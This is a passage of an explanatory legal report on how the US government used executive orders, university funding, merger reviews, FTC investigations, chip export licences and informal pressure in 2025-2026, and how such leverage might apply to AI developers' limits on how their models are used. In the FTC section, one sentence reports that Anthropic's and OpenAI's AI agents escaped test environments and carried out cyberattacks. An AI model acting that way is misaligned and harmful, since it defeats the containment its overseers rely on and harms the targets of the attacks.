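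The section on security clearances has the best chance on appeal. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to second-guess decisions about who can be trusted with secrets. Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, reports that a government lawyer at the May 14 hearing called such decisions unreviewable even if a president denied clearances to all Catholics or all Asians. The firms argue that *Egan* protects judgments about individuals, and that nobody made one about Perkins Coie's reservists. Two of the three judges on the panel are Obama appointees, and the third, Neomi Rao, is a Trump appointee. Rao questioned whether precedent left the court any room to decide the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, which expected a ruling within weeks.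 Law360's running list of developments in the appeal, *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, ends with the May hearing.

### Columbia and Harvard

The government used research money to press universities. On March 7, 2025, federal agencies cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, saying it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Six days later, they sent a letter saying that before negotiations could start, Columbia had to ban masks that hid protesters' identities, put student discipline under the president's office, and place its department of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African studies under outside control for at least five years.

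Columbia accepted most of these demands on March 21, though it appointed an administrator to review its Middle East programmes instead of handing over the department. The government still withheld the money, and Columbia had to negotiate for four more months. On July 23 it agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle discrimination claims by Jewish employees. It also agreed to supply admissions data and accept an outside monitor. In return it regained most of the cancelled grants and could compete for new ones. Columbia admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement gives the government no power to dictate its hiring, admissions decisions or academic speech.

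On April 11, the government demanded that Harvard change its hiring, admissions and governance and submit to an outside audit of the range of political views among its students and staff. Harvard rejected the terms on April 14, and within hours the government froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. The Department of Homeland Security later tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the move.

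On September 3, 2025, Burroughs ruled for Harvard on the funding cuts. She accepted that antisemitism had been a real problem on campus and that Harvard had been too slow to deal with it. But she found little connection between that problem and the research that had lost funding, and concluded that the government had retaliated against Harvard for refusing its demands. The agencies had also skipped the steps that Title VI, the civil rights law they relied on, requires before an agency cuts funds: seeking voluntary compliance, holding a hearing, making a formal finding and reporting to Congress.

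Harvard's win in court protected its grants for the time being but did not end the pressure. The government appealed in December 2025. In February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion from Harvard, and the Justice Department sued the university for admissions records.

Burroughs also found that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions. The government may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if that person had no right to the benefit. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), where a college teacher said he had lost his job for criticising the college's governing board. The government can still decide what to fund. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court distinguished conditions that define a funded programme from conditions that use the money to control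 speech outside it. Congress could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution through its HIV grants, but it could not make American grant recipients adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify which disease Harvard studies with a grant, but it can't use the grant to control the political views of the university's staff.

A settlement can make it hard to get a court to rule on the underlying legal question. In June 2025 a judge in New York dismissed a suit by faculty unions over the cuts at Columbia because the unions lacked standing, and Columbia itself had not sued. Faculty groups in California won an order in November 2025 from Judge Lin, who was handling Anthropic's case four months later. The order barred the government from using funding cuts to force changes on the University of California, from which it had demanded more than $1 billion.

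### How far the comparison with AI vendors holds

Howell ruled before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, but she relied on the same precedent that Lin later did, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The two disputes are most alike in the government's pressure on business partners. Trump's order threatened the federal contracts of the firm's clients, and Hegseth's ban threatened the military business of any company that dealt with Anthropic, so clients in both cases had to consider leaving over a dispute they were not part of.

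The timing was similar too. Trump signed findings against Perkins Coie without hearing from the firm, and the EEOC began its inquiry without the required charge. Hegseth announced the ban on dealing with Anthropic before he had signed a formal finding under the supply-chain statutes. Because clients and investors respond to the announcement of a penalty, it can do much of the damage before a court can act.

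But an AI vendor sells the government the product in dispute. Perkins Coie sold the government nothing, and the administration wanted to punish it for the clients it had represented. The Pentagon was already using Claude and wanted to change the terms of use. The customer argument, which was weak against Perkins Coie, is therefore serious against an AI vendor, and the balancing test that Howell refused to apply becomes relevant.

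The rule on conditions leads to a similar result. A contract term on how the Pentagon may use Claude defines what the Pentagon is buying, much as a grant defines the research a university will do. A vendor would have a much stronger case if the government required it to stop campaigning for AI regulation in order to get the contract. Universities fall in between, since the government paid for Harvard's research but its demands mostly concerned other parts of the university.

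The hardest question for a vendor is whether the government would have acted even if the vendor had kept quiet. Trump's order against Perkins Coie cited the firm's cases and opinions as its reasons, whereas the Pentagon can say it would have dropped any supplier that refused an essential contract term. That explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but it is a much weaker explanation for telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

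## Merger approvals, licences and investigations as leverage, 2025 to 2026

Officials can press a company that is waiting for a regulator's approval by delaying the decision, whereas Trump had to issue an executive order to press the law firm Perkins Coie. In 2025 and 2026, two American agencies obtained promises about diversity programmes, news coverage and advertising from companies that wanted to merge. They were the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and telecoms networks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC also used its power to demand documents, and by late 2026 it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

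### Why a pending approval gives leverage

The FCC must approve any takeover of a company that holds broadcast licences before it can go ahead. *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the FCC order approving the sale of CBS's owner, sets out the test. The agency first checks that the deal breaks no statute or rule. It then looks for harm to the public interest, including harm to competition, on which it takes a "somewhat broader" view than the Justice Department. Finally, it considers the benefits, which the companies have to prove. It can also impose conditions or accept promises from the companies. If it still cannot find that the deal serves the public interest, it must send the case to a hearing, which causes more delay.

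A company cannot easily tell what will satisfy a standard this broad. Paramount also had reason to hurry, because it had ended 2023 with $14.6 billion of long-term debt and the $1.5 billion of new capital its buyers had promised depended on the sale going through.

Courts seldom review the promises companies make to win approval for a deal, because a company whose deal is approved has no reason to sue. Outsiders can object, but the FCC decided that nobody who opposed the Paramount sale had standing to file a formal petition against it.

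The FTC has less freedom under the law. To block a merger, it normally has to persuade a court that the deal would harm competition. But companies in a hurry often accept a consent order, a settlement that the commissioners can approve themselves after inviting public comments.

### Verizon, Paramount and Nexstar

In January 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, publicly advised companies seeking the agency's approval for deals to find "any invidious forms of DEI discrimination" and end them immediately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Ends DEI Programs as FCC Reviews $9.6B Frontier Deal*. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) Verizon was then seeking approval to buy Frontier, a broadband company. Carr wrote to Verizon about its diversity practices in February, and it ended its DEI programmes in May.

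The FCC approved the merger on May 16, 2025, the same day Carr praised Verizon's decision as a step forward for equal opportunity. Three senior officials issued the approval, *Frontier Communications Parent, Inc. and Verizon Communications, Inc. Application for Consent* (2025), without a vote of the commissioners. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger*, the agency found that the merger was unlikely to harm competition and would help complete fibre connections that Frontier could not afford to finish alone. Those economic reasons would have supported approval whatever Verizon's employment policies were. Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Wins FCC Nod for Frontier Deal After Ditching DEI* (2025) described Verizon's changes to its diversity policies as "agency demands".

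The promises made in Paramount's sale to Skydance, a film company, went further because they covered journalism. The FCC accepted the $8 billion deal for review on September 6, 2024. In December the Center for American Rights, a law firm that accused CBS of bias, asked the agency to attach conditions, and later suggested an ombudsman. On July 22, 2025, Skydance promised Carr that the new company would have no DEI programmes, that its programming would reflect a range of political viewpoints, and that it would keep an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the sale two days later by two votes to one.

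In a footnote, the FCC says that its approval "is not conditional", though the conclusion makes the approval "subject to the commitments" it had accepted. By treating Skydance's promises as voluntary, the FCC could welcome commitments about content that it might not have been able to order. When labour unions asked it to require minimum levels of programming made by their members, it replied that the First Amendment and the Communications Act's ban on censorship prevented this.

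Carr defended the result in an announcement from the FCC (2025), saying that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly. His colleague Olivia Trusty called the sale "the free market at work" in *Statement of Commissioner Trusty on FCC Approval of Merger* (2025). Anna Gomez, who voted against it, said the agency was imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, made the same complaint in *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*. The ombudsman had some precedent, since the FCC had accepted a similar mechanism when Comcast bought NBC Universal in 2011.

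Gomez also accused the FCC of pressing Paramount to settle Trump's private lawsuit against CBS over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount settled for $16 million about three weeks before the approval. The FCC called the lawsuit unrelated to its review. Skydance's promises are certainly connected to the approval because they are in the order, but the evidence linking the lawsuit to the approval is the timing and Gomez's account.

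In 2026 the FCC moved much faster on a deal that the president supported. On March 19 its Media Bureau approved Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another owner of local television stations. The review took 121 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nexstar-TEGNA Deal Sails Through Carr’s FCC in a Speedy 121 Days*, which credits Nexstar with persuading Trump to back the deal. Paramount had waited 321 days, though the comparison is not quite fair because Skydance changed its ownership plans in October 2024 and the FCC had to invite comments again. The FCC (2026) said Nexstar's commitments would bring investment in local news and help stations counter the power of national programmers. Opponents announced two lawsuits against the merger on the day of the approval, Bauder reported in *FCC approves merger of local television owners Nexstar and Tegna*.

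### Advertising agencies and the FTC

In June 2025 the FTC agreed to let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, on terms it made final in September. The main term, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), bars Omnicom from agreeing with anyone else to withhold advertising because of a publisher's political or ideological views. Omnicom must also cooperate with FTC investigations. An advertiser can still tell Omnicom to avoid particular publishers, but the instruction must be explicit and specific to that advertiser, according to the FTC (2025).

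The FTC argued that advertising firms had coordinated, partly through industry associations, on which websites to avoid, which could cost publishers revenue. This is a legitimate competition concern, because rivals who jointly agree to boycott someone can break antitrust law, and a merger leaves fewer rivals who need to coordinate. But the order singles out political boycotts, a condition that Axios' *FTC approves Omnicom, IPG merger* (2025) called rare. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argued that the FTC had ignored more likely harms to competition. One of the group's lawyers, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, said the order "polices lawful expressive conduct".

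The FTC then extended these terms to companies that were not seeking merger approval. On April 15, 2026, it and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, three of the largest remaining agencies, and announced settlements with them. The FTC alleged that since 2018 the agencies had colluded with Omnicom and Interpublic on a shared "Brand Safety Floor", a minimum standard for where ads could appear, and had used it against sites accused of misinformation. WPP told PYMNTS that it settled without admitting or denying the claims (*Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*). Another agency, Havas, later accepted a similar order. Within about a year, a condition on one merger had come to bind much of the industry, though no court had ruled on the FTC's theory.

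### The demand to Media Matters

The FTC had meanwhile been investigating groups whose research advertisers used. One was Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 the group reported that companies' ads were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded its records. Federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation.

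On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent its own civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It covered 20 categories of material, including the group's editorial methods, budgets and contacts with organisations that rate websites. The agency said it was investigating collusion behind advertising boycotts, but the demand did not explain the suspected violation, which the statute requires it to do.

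Normally, the recipient of such a demand can't contest it until the FTC asks a court to enforce it, which the FTC may never do. But Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the demand on August 15. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, called a court order at that stage "almost unheard of".

In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of three D.C. Circuit judges refused on October 23 to suspend Sooknanan's order. They reasoned that the FTC's demand was already doing damage, since other groups had stopped working with Media Matters and it had held back from reporting on the conditions the FTC set for Omnicom. As evidence of motive, Media Matters could point to Andrew Ferguson's promise, before he became FTC chairman, to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He later hired staff who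 had publicly insulted the group, which Media Matters could also cite.

The majority cautioned that the facts were "presumably unique" and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". The third judge, Justin Walker, thought the evidence of retaliation was "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The FTC warned that the order could hamper government investigations generally.

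After the judges heard the full appeal in April 2026, the FTC tried to drop it. It said the settlement with the advertising agencies meant it no longer needed the documents (MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026)). It also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate news sites. Media Matters opposed the dismissal, and the two sides settled on May 4. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised never to send it a similar demand.

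Media Matters won, but the settlement prevented a final appeals ruling that others could rely on. The FTC also had its orders against the ad agencies by then. NewsGuard complained that those orders had "substantially broadened" the retaliation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Early challenges may now be somewhat easier because the Supreme Court ruled that spring for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. Media Matters said that ruling supported its own right to sue, as Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*.

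### What AI developers have faced

An AI developer has no broadcast licence to lose, but it may need regulators to accept an investment, a new corporate structure or a sale of shares. It also has to answer investigators. The main examples from 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Approval or inquiry | What officials were examining | Link to use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| American and British competition reviews of big investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google were gaining too much influence | None known |
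| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Whether it would keep to its charitable mission | None known; officials asked for more safety oversight |
| FTC study of companion chatbots, from September 2025 | Effects on children and teenagers | None known |
| Letters from state attorneys general, 2025 | Mostly child safety; in Missouri, chatbots that ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism | None known; the complaints concerned chatbots' answers |
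| FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, 2026 | Possible harm to consumers | Only a suggestion that the government is singling out Anthropic |
| Anthropic's share offering, 2026 | What the company tells investors | Only Anthropic's own warning about political backlash |

None of these cases provides public evidence that a regulator used antitrust law, consumer law or a withheld approval to make an AI developer remove a use restriction.

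OpenAI's restructuring shows that a pending approval can change an AI developer's plans. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made several commitments, including keeping its nonprofit parent in control and giving a safety committee the power to stop a model's release. The state officials used much the same leverage as the FCC, but to make the company more cautious.

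The FTC's 2026 investigation is the case most likely to raise suspicion. The agency opened it that summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, the FTC ordered some of the company's executives to testify.

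There is little evidence for the claim by Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, and OpenAI had also received a demand for documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, which is an ordinary reason for a consumer regulator to ask questions. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models, but an inquiry into whether safeguards are too weak is more likely to lead to tighter limits than looser ones.

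Anthropic's warning is also weak evidence of a link. Its share prospectus mentions "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It doesn't name Trump or his administration, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk, and government contractors routinely give such warnings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic's safety positions also include support for AI regulation, so even proven hostility to those positions would not show that officials wanted a particular restriction removed.

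If the FTC used an investigation this way, a developer would have a harder case than Media Matters had. The developer would need to show that the demand was already damaging its speech, and then meet the retaliation test that Howell applied to Perkins Coie. The reported cyberattacks would help the government argue that it would have investigated anyway.

The FTC's case against the advertising agencies suggests a more direct way to attack a restriction. If several AI developers agreed to forbid a use, an official could call their common standard collusion, as the FTC did with the Brand Safety Floor. The argument would not work against a limit that one company set by itself and that its rivals were free to ignore.

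## Export licences for AI chips as leverage, 2025 to 2026

Export licences give the Commerce Department leverage for as long as a chip maker wants to sell advanced AI chips to restricted countries, whereas a merger review gives officials leverage only while the deal is pending. In 2025 and 2026, President Trump used the licences to claim a share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China for the government, and his administration linked licences for the Gulf states to investment in the United States.

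### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods need an export licence and who may receive them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security handles applications and consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, which can appeal a decision as far as the president. The bureau announces in advance how it will treat each type of export, such as with a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case" review, in which officials promise only to consider the application.

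The department can change these policies overnight, because the Act exempts its rules from the usual public notice and comment. It can also tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers Nvidia's H200 chip, shows how much discretion officials keep. It requires an independent laboratory to test the chips, and lets the bureau disqualify any laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter that was using the laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

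The department has no binding deadline in practice. Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets a target of 30 days for most applications, but only as the "sense of Congress", which applicants cannot enforce. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information. Nvidia has warned investors that it may lose a sale before the government decides on the licence.

Officials can also speed up export licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 exports faster. In some cases he reportedly told them to approve exports over other departments' objections.

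A company refused a licence has little chance in court. The 2018 Act excludes these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied that narrow test and declined to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company.

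### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told the company that the chip now needed a licence, and told AMD the same about some of its chips. The government cited the risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

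Nvidia first estimated that the export licence requirement would cost it $5.5 billion. Szkutak (2025) reported in *Nvidia expects to lose billions in revenue* that the company eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter. AMD's charge, mostly for its MI308 chip, was about $800 million.

In July 2025, Nvidia and AMD said that Washington would let them resume chip sales to China. On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported that the companies had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales to secure export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

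The government granted H20 licences that month but never turned the 15% into a rule. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of payment but had published no regulation requiring it. The company would not pay without "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*.

Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 had hidden back doors and discouraged companies from buying it. By late October 2025, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under the licences, and a 15% payment on those sales would be $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in December that AMD was prepared to pay the 15%.

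### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the sales revenue. AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms. This time the administration used two formal measures to collect the money.

The first was the January 2026 licensing rule, which moved both chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule does not mention a payment, but it applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington (2026) pointed out. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, have a laboratory test them there, and then ship them to China.

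Trump imposed the second measure on January 14, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation puts a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods, so the tariff falls almost entirely on chips imported for re-export.

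The Commerce Department began granting H200 licences in February 2026, but China again held back the sales. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese officials let in the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. A 25% tariff would come to $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing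 would not approve large-scale imports. AMD's MI325X is still subject to the same licensing rule and tariff.

### What a licence is worth

Nvidia's losses in the spring of 2025 give a rough idea of why it agreed to pay. Without a licence, it lost $2.5 billion in H20 sales and took the $4.5 billion charge. The government's 15% share of those sales would have been $375 million.

In August 2025, Nvidia estimated that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if political obstacles cleared, Fortune reported. A larger example uses the upper figure and assumes, for illustration, that the chips cost half their price to make and that the tariff applies to the full sale price.

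| Situation | Revenue | Cost of chips | Paid to the government | Left for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, no payment | $5bn | $2.5bn | $0 | $2.5bn |
| Licence, 15% share | $5bn | $2.5bn | $0.75bn | $1.75bn |
| Licence, 25% tariff | $5bn | $2.5bn | $1.25bn | $1.25bn |
| No licence, chips not yet made | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No licence, chips already made | $0 | $2.5bn | $0 | a loss of $2.5bn |

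A licence is worth paying for if the government's percentage is smaller than the profit margin on the chips, which is 50% in this example. A company that has already made chips it cannot sell elsewhere is better off accepting almost any percentage. Nvidia was in roughly that position in the summer of 2025, after writing off billions of dollars of inventory.

### The legal objections

The Constitution bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court reads this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government called the charge a fee for using ports, but the Court held that a fee must match the service the exporter receives, and that cargo value was a poor measure of that service. A 15% share of revenue looks even less like a fee for a service.

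In the 2018 Act, Congress also barred officials from charging a licence fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application". This ban seems to cover a payment that a company agrees to make to get its licence.

In August 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal. The government could have argued that it had not taxed anyone because the companies had agreed to pay. An applicant's consent might weaken its own constitutional complaint, but it does not give officials a power that Congress has denied them. A better argument would have been that chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China were not exported "from any State".

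The government had a much stronger answer with the 2026 tariff, because it is a charge on imports, to which the export clause does not apply, and is not attached to the licence application. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court had already upheld charges on oil imports under that law in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976).

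A court might still consider the combined effect of the two measures, since the licensing rule forces the chips into the country and the tariff then taxes the ones that leave. The national security finding also seems a poor fit for these chips. The proclamation says the United States depends too heavily on foreign semiconductors, but an H200 that passes briefly through an American laboratory on its way to Shenzhen does not add to that dependence.

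### Why neither company sued

As of early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor AMD is publicly known to have challenged the payments, and nobody else was well placed to do so. Federal courts hear claims only from people injured by the government's conduct. Members of Congress and taxpayers who dislike a deal usually fail that test. Chinese customers might have claimed injury from higher prices, but Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to them.

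The two companies could have shown an injury once they had paid, but they had little to gain from suing. Suppose Nvidia was certain to defeat the 15% share and risked only that officials would withhold its licence in response. In the example above, winning would raise its profit from $1.75 billion to $2.5 billion, while losing the licence would cut it to zero. Suing would raise Nvidia's expected profit only if the chance of losing the licence was below 30%, which is the government's 15% share divided by the 50% profit margin. If Nvidia had already made the chips, the chance would have to be below 15%.

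A lawsuit against the 25% tariff passes this test more easily because there is more money to recover, but Nvidia would be much less likely to win. Suing would also have put either company's other business at risk. Nvidia needs licences for several other countries, and although officials could not legally punish it for suing, they could still process an application slowly. While the 15% remained only an expectation, Nvidia could wait and not pay, which was cheaper than going to court.

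### The Gulf agreements

Since October 2023, American companies have also needed licences to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials worried that China would get the chips or access to them. When Trump visited the region in May 2025, he and the Emirati president announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies building there.

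In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones. Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department did not issue the first Nvidia licences under the agreement until the autumn, after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest as much in the United States as the chips were worth, and that those licences did not cover G42.

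G42 had to wait until November 2025, when the department authorised it and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Earlier that week, the Saudi crown prince had visited the White House and raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

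Promises of investment are easier to defend in law than a cut of sales. They are not payments to the Treasury, and the 2018 Act tells officials to consider the effect of export controls on the American economy. But these promises give officials similar leverage, because the department can hold back each batch of chips until it is satisfied with the investment.

### Licences and limits on use

None of these deals is publicly known to have required an AI developer to drop a use restriction. The government wanted money, investment and assurances that the chips would not help rival armies. The conditions it did set on use added limits. An exporter applying for an H200 licence must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence purposes. If the buyer rents out computing power, it and its customers need the bureau's approval to pass on models trained on the chips to any user not named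 in the application.

The government extended this approach in November 2026. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify who is using their chips, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A chip maker therefore cannot rely on its relations with the bureau to predict how the White House will use the licensing power.

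Export licensing gives officials leverage over AI developers mainly through the developers' data centres. OpenAI, for instance, planned to use part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which needs licensed chips. An official who wanted OpenAI to loosen a policy could delay those licences without giving a reason, and the company would find it hard to prove why they were delayed.

Requiring licences to export the models themselves would give officials more direct leverage. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) of the most capable unpublished models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, though foreign customers could still use Chinese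 models through websites and apps without a licence.

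## Informal pressure and companies that complied in advance, 2024 to 2025

An official who has no licence to withhold from a company can still pressure it by phoning it or criticising it on social media, a practice known as jawboning. A company can also comply in advance, by changing its conduct to suit a government that has not yet ordered or formally threatened anything. Between January 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Apple all changed policies in ways that suited officials in Washington. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a company gave in to pressure or simply wanted the business.

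### When persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court drew the line between advice and threats in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of publications it thought harmful to the young, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done in response. The commission said it was only giving advice, and it had no power to punish anyone itself. But the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so the Court held that the distributor's cooperation was not voluntary.

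In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a much more powerful regulator, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, in February 2018 that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. Vullo also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA. Some of the NRA's insurance did break New York law, and Lloyd's and two other firms paid fines totalling $13.3 million.

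The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim, assuming at this stage that its account was true. An official may criticise a group and enforce the law against it, but she may not use her enforcement powers to make companies punish the group for its speech. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that someone could reasonably take as a threat of government action. Lower courts usually look at the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive, and an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them.

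The NRA never collected damages from Vullo. In 2025, an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law at the time clearly made their conduct illegal. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), four weeks after its NRA ruling, made such cases harder to bring. Two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform removed a particular plaintiff's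 posts on it. That was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun removing some of the posts before the officials contacted them.

The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure. But officials were contacting the platforms much less by the time one plaintiff, the activist Jill Hines, sued in 2022. The platforms could also keep enforcing the same rules whatever a court told the government.

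The Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. The settlement bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from coercing social media companies into removing content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The Justice Department has cited the settlement as proof of organised censorship under Biden, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the case never came close to proving that.

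An AI developer pressed to drop a use restriction would be better placed to sue than the *Murthy* plaintiffs were, because it would know why it had changed its policy. It would still have to prove that officials threatened it and did so because of protected speech. If it gave in and kept quiet, nobody else would be well placed to sue, because people who feared surveillance by the model would have to show that official pressure, rather than the developer's commercial judgement, had caused the change.

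### Telling compliance from a business decision

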